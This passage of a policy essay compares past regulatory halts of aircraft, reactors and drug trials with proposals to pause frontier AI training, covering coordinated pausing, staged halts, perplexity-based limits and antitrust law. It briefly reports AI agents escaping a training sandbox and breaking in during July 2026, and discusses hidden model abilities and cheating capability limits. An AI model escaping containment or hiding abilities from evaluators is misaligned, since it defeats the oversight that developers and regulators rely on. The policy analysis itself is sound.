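Famous cases are a biased sample because people write about halts and disasters, but rarely about warnings that a regulator examined and set aside without anything going wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator receives 200 serious warnings and orders ten halts. Of the other 190 products, three cause disasters and the rest cause no further trouble. A history of the famous cases would contain ten halts and three disasters, so leaving a product in use would seem to end badly every time, when it actually did so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

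The known cases in aviation, nuclear power and medicine where nothing was halted do not correct this bias, because most of them became known through a famous accident or halt. The 737-900ER, for example, drew attention only because a 737-9 had lost its door plug. The medical record is also incomplete because the FDA does not usually announce which trials it has stopped.

A fairer sample would start from every warning or failure, whatever happened next. The US database behind the beta estimates comes closer. It recorded 405 shared-cause events at American reactors from 1997 to 2020, and every component in the group failed completely in only 69 of them. None of the 405 events led the United States to shut down its whole reactor fleet.

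Hindsight is biased as well. A halt that prevents an accident can look unnecessary because nothing happened. Halts also lead to the inspections that later justify them, as when airlines found nine more cracked blades in grounded 777s. When a product stays in use, people may never inspect it closely enough to learn whether it has the flaw.

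## Applying the precedents to halts on AI training

The June 2026 order cut off access to two finished models but let Anthropic keep training. A halt on training would come earlier, when a model still in development shows a dangerous ability. The leading developers are often only months apart and use similar methods, so the same ability may soon appear in a rival's model. Researchers and companies have proposed halts ranging from one model lineage to all frontier training.

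### Must similar models stop too?

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an early scheme for a class-wide halt. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers would hear of the result and stop work on similar models too, and none of them would publish related research. They could resume once they had analysed the capability, added safeguards and met safety thresholds.

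Alaga and Schuett did not define "similar". They suggested comparing models by architecture, size, training data or computing power, but left the measures and cut-offs to later research. They also set no threshold for failing the tests. They said it should be high, because a pause is disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model would pass.

AI models are easy to compare by size and computing power, as reactors were by age in Germany in 2011, but these measures may be only loosely related to the danger. It matters more whether a rival's model can do the same dangerous thing, and testing the model is the way to find out.

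Another approach avoids the problem of similarity by stopping only the developer whose model has crossed the limit. Its rivals keep training until their own models reach the limit. If the stopped developer can show that it understands its model well enough to continue safely, it resumes training. If it can't, its rivals catch up and have to stop too. This approach requires a limit well below the real danger, and every rival has to test often enough to notice when its model reaches that limit.

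### How long can one company stop alone?

Suppose a leading developer stops for D months, and its nearest rival, g months behind, carries on past the limit. The halt then delays the first model beyond the limit by D or g, whichever is shorter:

delay = min(D, g)

If the rival is three months behind, a six-week halt gains the full six weeks, and the leader is still ahead when it resumes. A six-month halt gains only three months, and the rival is three months ahead by the end. A longer halt can gain more time if the rival also stops at the limit until it has adequate safeguards. This simple model assumes that the rival keeps the same pace in response to the halt.

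In 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that estimate, one company can stop for weeks without losing its lead, but would lose it in a halt as long as the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding.

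### What the companies proposed in 2026

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had made the same point in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less than a joint one. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Such a pause would need well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

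Critics questioned Anthropic's motive for calling for a pause. According to Outlook Business, AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that the company wanted people to discuss a pause it did not plan to take. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. The later six-week delay is some evidence that the company was sincere, but it was short, and its offer of a longer pause depended on what its rivals did.

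In July, employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a pause later. They did not ask for a pause itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

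In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on companies to slow capabilities progress. He argued that every frontier developer should behave as though the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conditional offer in June, unless he meant a general stop rather than a temporary, verified one.

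OpenAI proposed a shared limit in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

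Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity reflects only pretraining and not the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

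Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which weakens as developers find ways to get more capability from the same computers.

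### The case for stopping one developer

A narrow halt makes most sense when the fault lies in how one company trains, protects or supervises its models. Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX dealt with MCAS, its faulty flight-control software, because no other airliner had it. After Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped gene therapy trials only at the institute whose staff had broken the rules. If a developer's faulty test environment lets agents escape, stopping a rival whose test environment is sound does little good.

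A developer can also stop its own training the same day, before anyone has agreed on which other models are similar, and its staff already have the records they need to investigate. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Stopping one product can also be easier to defend in court than stopping a whole class, as German nuclear cases show. Hesse lost the case over its shutdown of the Biblis reactors partly because it had not met the legal conditions for stopping them, and the Constitutional Court found no good reason for closing Krümmel along with the oldest plants. If a government stopped every AI developer at once, a company whose model had passed every test could raise similar objections.

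The precedents give less support to a narrow halt when the danger comes from the capability itself, because rivals are likely to develop the same capability. A company that reports a dangerous result also falls behind competitors that don't report theirs, which gives it a motive like Chubu's to mislead the regulator.

### The case for stopping every developer

Developers often adopt the same methods at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing suggests a shared cause, though the best score does not measure how much each company improved.

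The FDA's first hold on drugs that block nerve growth factor is the closest precedent for a class-wide halt on training, because the drugs shared a target and were still experimental. A training halt would also leave existing AI products in use, just as China's pause on approving new reactors left existing reactors running.

Japan's experience after Fukushima provides a different argument for halting a whole class. Until the new standards existed, even a safe reactor had no credible test to pass. Similarly, if nobody can reliably test whether a frontier model is safe, no developer can prove that its model should be exempt. Japan's experience also shows the risk of an open-ended halt, because some reactors stayed shut long after regulators could judge them individually.

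A class-wide halt could also treat careful developers unfairly, as the EU treated Slovakia when it made the country close the Bohunice V1 nuclear plant after a major upgrade. A halt would be easier to defend if a developer could resume training by showing that its own safeguards worked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A capability trigger could halt the training of a model that has hurt nobody, whereas most of the earlier halts followed a crash, an accident or an injured patient. The FDA's power to put a clinical trial on hold for lack of information is a better precedent than an airworthiness directive, because the agency does not have to find that the drug is dangerous.

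If one AI developer stops, its rivals continue towards the same dangerous capability, possibly with weaker safeguards. By contrast, Airbus's jets did not become more likely to develop the MAX's fault when Boeing could not deliver the plane. For AI, which company reaches the capability next is therefore a bigger concern than market share.

A grounded aircraft stays where it is, but a thief who copies a halted model's weights can run the model elsewhere. If the developer has already published the weights, it cannot restrict access to them at all. Stopping training does not prevent copying, so a halt also has to cover the security of the existing model.

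**Progress can build up during a halt.** Jets don't improve in storage, but AI researchers can discover better training methods while a limit stops them from using those methods at scale. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods could leak to other developers, or cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the limit ends. They think the delay can still be worthwhile.

**No authority can stop every developer.** Aviation had a treaty under which countries recognise one another's certificates, and a US court enforced it when the FAA tried to keep out European DC-10s. The EU could require Lithuania to close reactors as a condition of membership, but it had no such leverage over Russia. AI has no comparable treaty, and training is easier to hide than a reactor. Amodei mentions in his second essay that the United States has taken steps with China towards an incident-reporting hotline. Developers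 could be warned through such a hotline, but it would give no one the power to make them stop.

### Widening a halt in stages

A government could combine the speed of a narrow halt with the protection of a wide one. It would stop one model lineage immediately, require rivals to run the same tests by a deadline, and widen the halt if their models also met the trigger. The FDA did something similar with gene therapy. It halted three closely related trials in 2002, then extended the halt to a whole group of trials in 2003 after a second case of leukaemia.

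| Stage | Action | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The developer stops the lineage, secures its weights and tells its government | FDA holds on the three most similar trials, 2002 |
| Next few weeks | Rivals test their strongest models, including unreleased ones | Switzerland's deadlines for proving that reactors could survive floods and earthquakes |
| When results arrive | Any lineage that crosses the trigger stops, as does any that its developer refuses to test | Switzerland's rule that a plant failing the test must shut down |
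| If several cross it, or the cause is a common method | All comparable training stops | FDA hold on retroviral stem-cell trials, 2003 |
| Release | Each lineage resumes when its developer meets the conditions | Japan's restarts, reactor by reactor |

The schedule would have to be much faster than the FDA's, which took five months from the first leukaemia case to the wide hold. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a 30-day deadline leaves two months to act on the results, while a 90-day deadline leaves none. To reduce the danger in the meantime, the government could bar rivals from starting any training run larger than their existing ones.

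Rivals need to know which test the model failed, but not how its developer produced the ability that the test detected. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers quickly report severe risks to their home governments, which could then pass the test on to rivals. Alaga and Schuett also suggested a single auditor that works with several companies and alerts all of them when one company's model fails.

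A clean test result doesn't prove that a product is safe, because the test may have missed a fault. In 1979, inspectors passed DC-10s that had cracked pylons. An AI developer that wants to keep training also has a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators may need to give a model extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden, as Larsen and colleagues propose for their perplexity limit.

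Those evaluators also need enough access and the freedom to report what they find. In its September plan, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A regulator could keep such evidence secret and still act on it, as the FDA does with confidential trial files, but a rival told to stop would struggle to challenge evidence it could not see.

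The order must also define training. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities while leaving some for safety research. It would count doubtful cases as capability work and largely ignore activities that need little computing. The proposal resembles a partial clinical hold. To check compliance, evaluators could use the kind of data in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how the company divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

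Widening a halt in stages works less well if the first model to cross the trigger could cause a catastrophe before rivals finish testing, or if several developers are likely to cross it within days. In either case, a regulator would have reason to start with a wide halt and release each developer once it passed the tests. The FAA did this within one aircraft type when it grounded every MD-11 until inspectors had cleared that particular plane.

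### What existing law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

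But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is a doubtful basis for stopping a training run. A company could also withdraw a model from Europe and keep training it, or use a model internally without selling it there. The threat of losing European customers still gives the Commission some influence over training, much as the prospect of membership gave the EU influence over Lithuania's reactors.

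US export controls can restrict who gets access to a model, and the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly it can use them against one company. But the controls do not directly forbid an American company from training a model with American staff on computers in the United States. Controls on advanced chips can make training abroad slower or more expensive, but they cannot make a Chinese developer stop when a model meets the trigger for a halt.

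A new US law could fill the gap. In November, Amodei outlined one that includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as control of Congress changes.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

Without such a law, American developers that agreed to halt training together would risk breaking antitrust law. None of the class-wide halts on reactors or drugs depended on competitors agreeing to stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever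 its purpose. A joint pause could look like such a deal.

Even if a court weighs the benefits, it may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

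The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. If each decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but none of them is obliged to keep to that decision. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. A formal agreement carries the most risk, because the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence that the companies made a deal.

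The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. That would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring developers to stop at a defined capability threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk, because a company that stops to comply with the law is not conspiring with its rivals.
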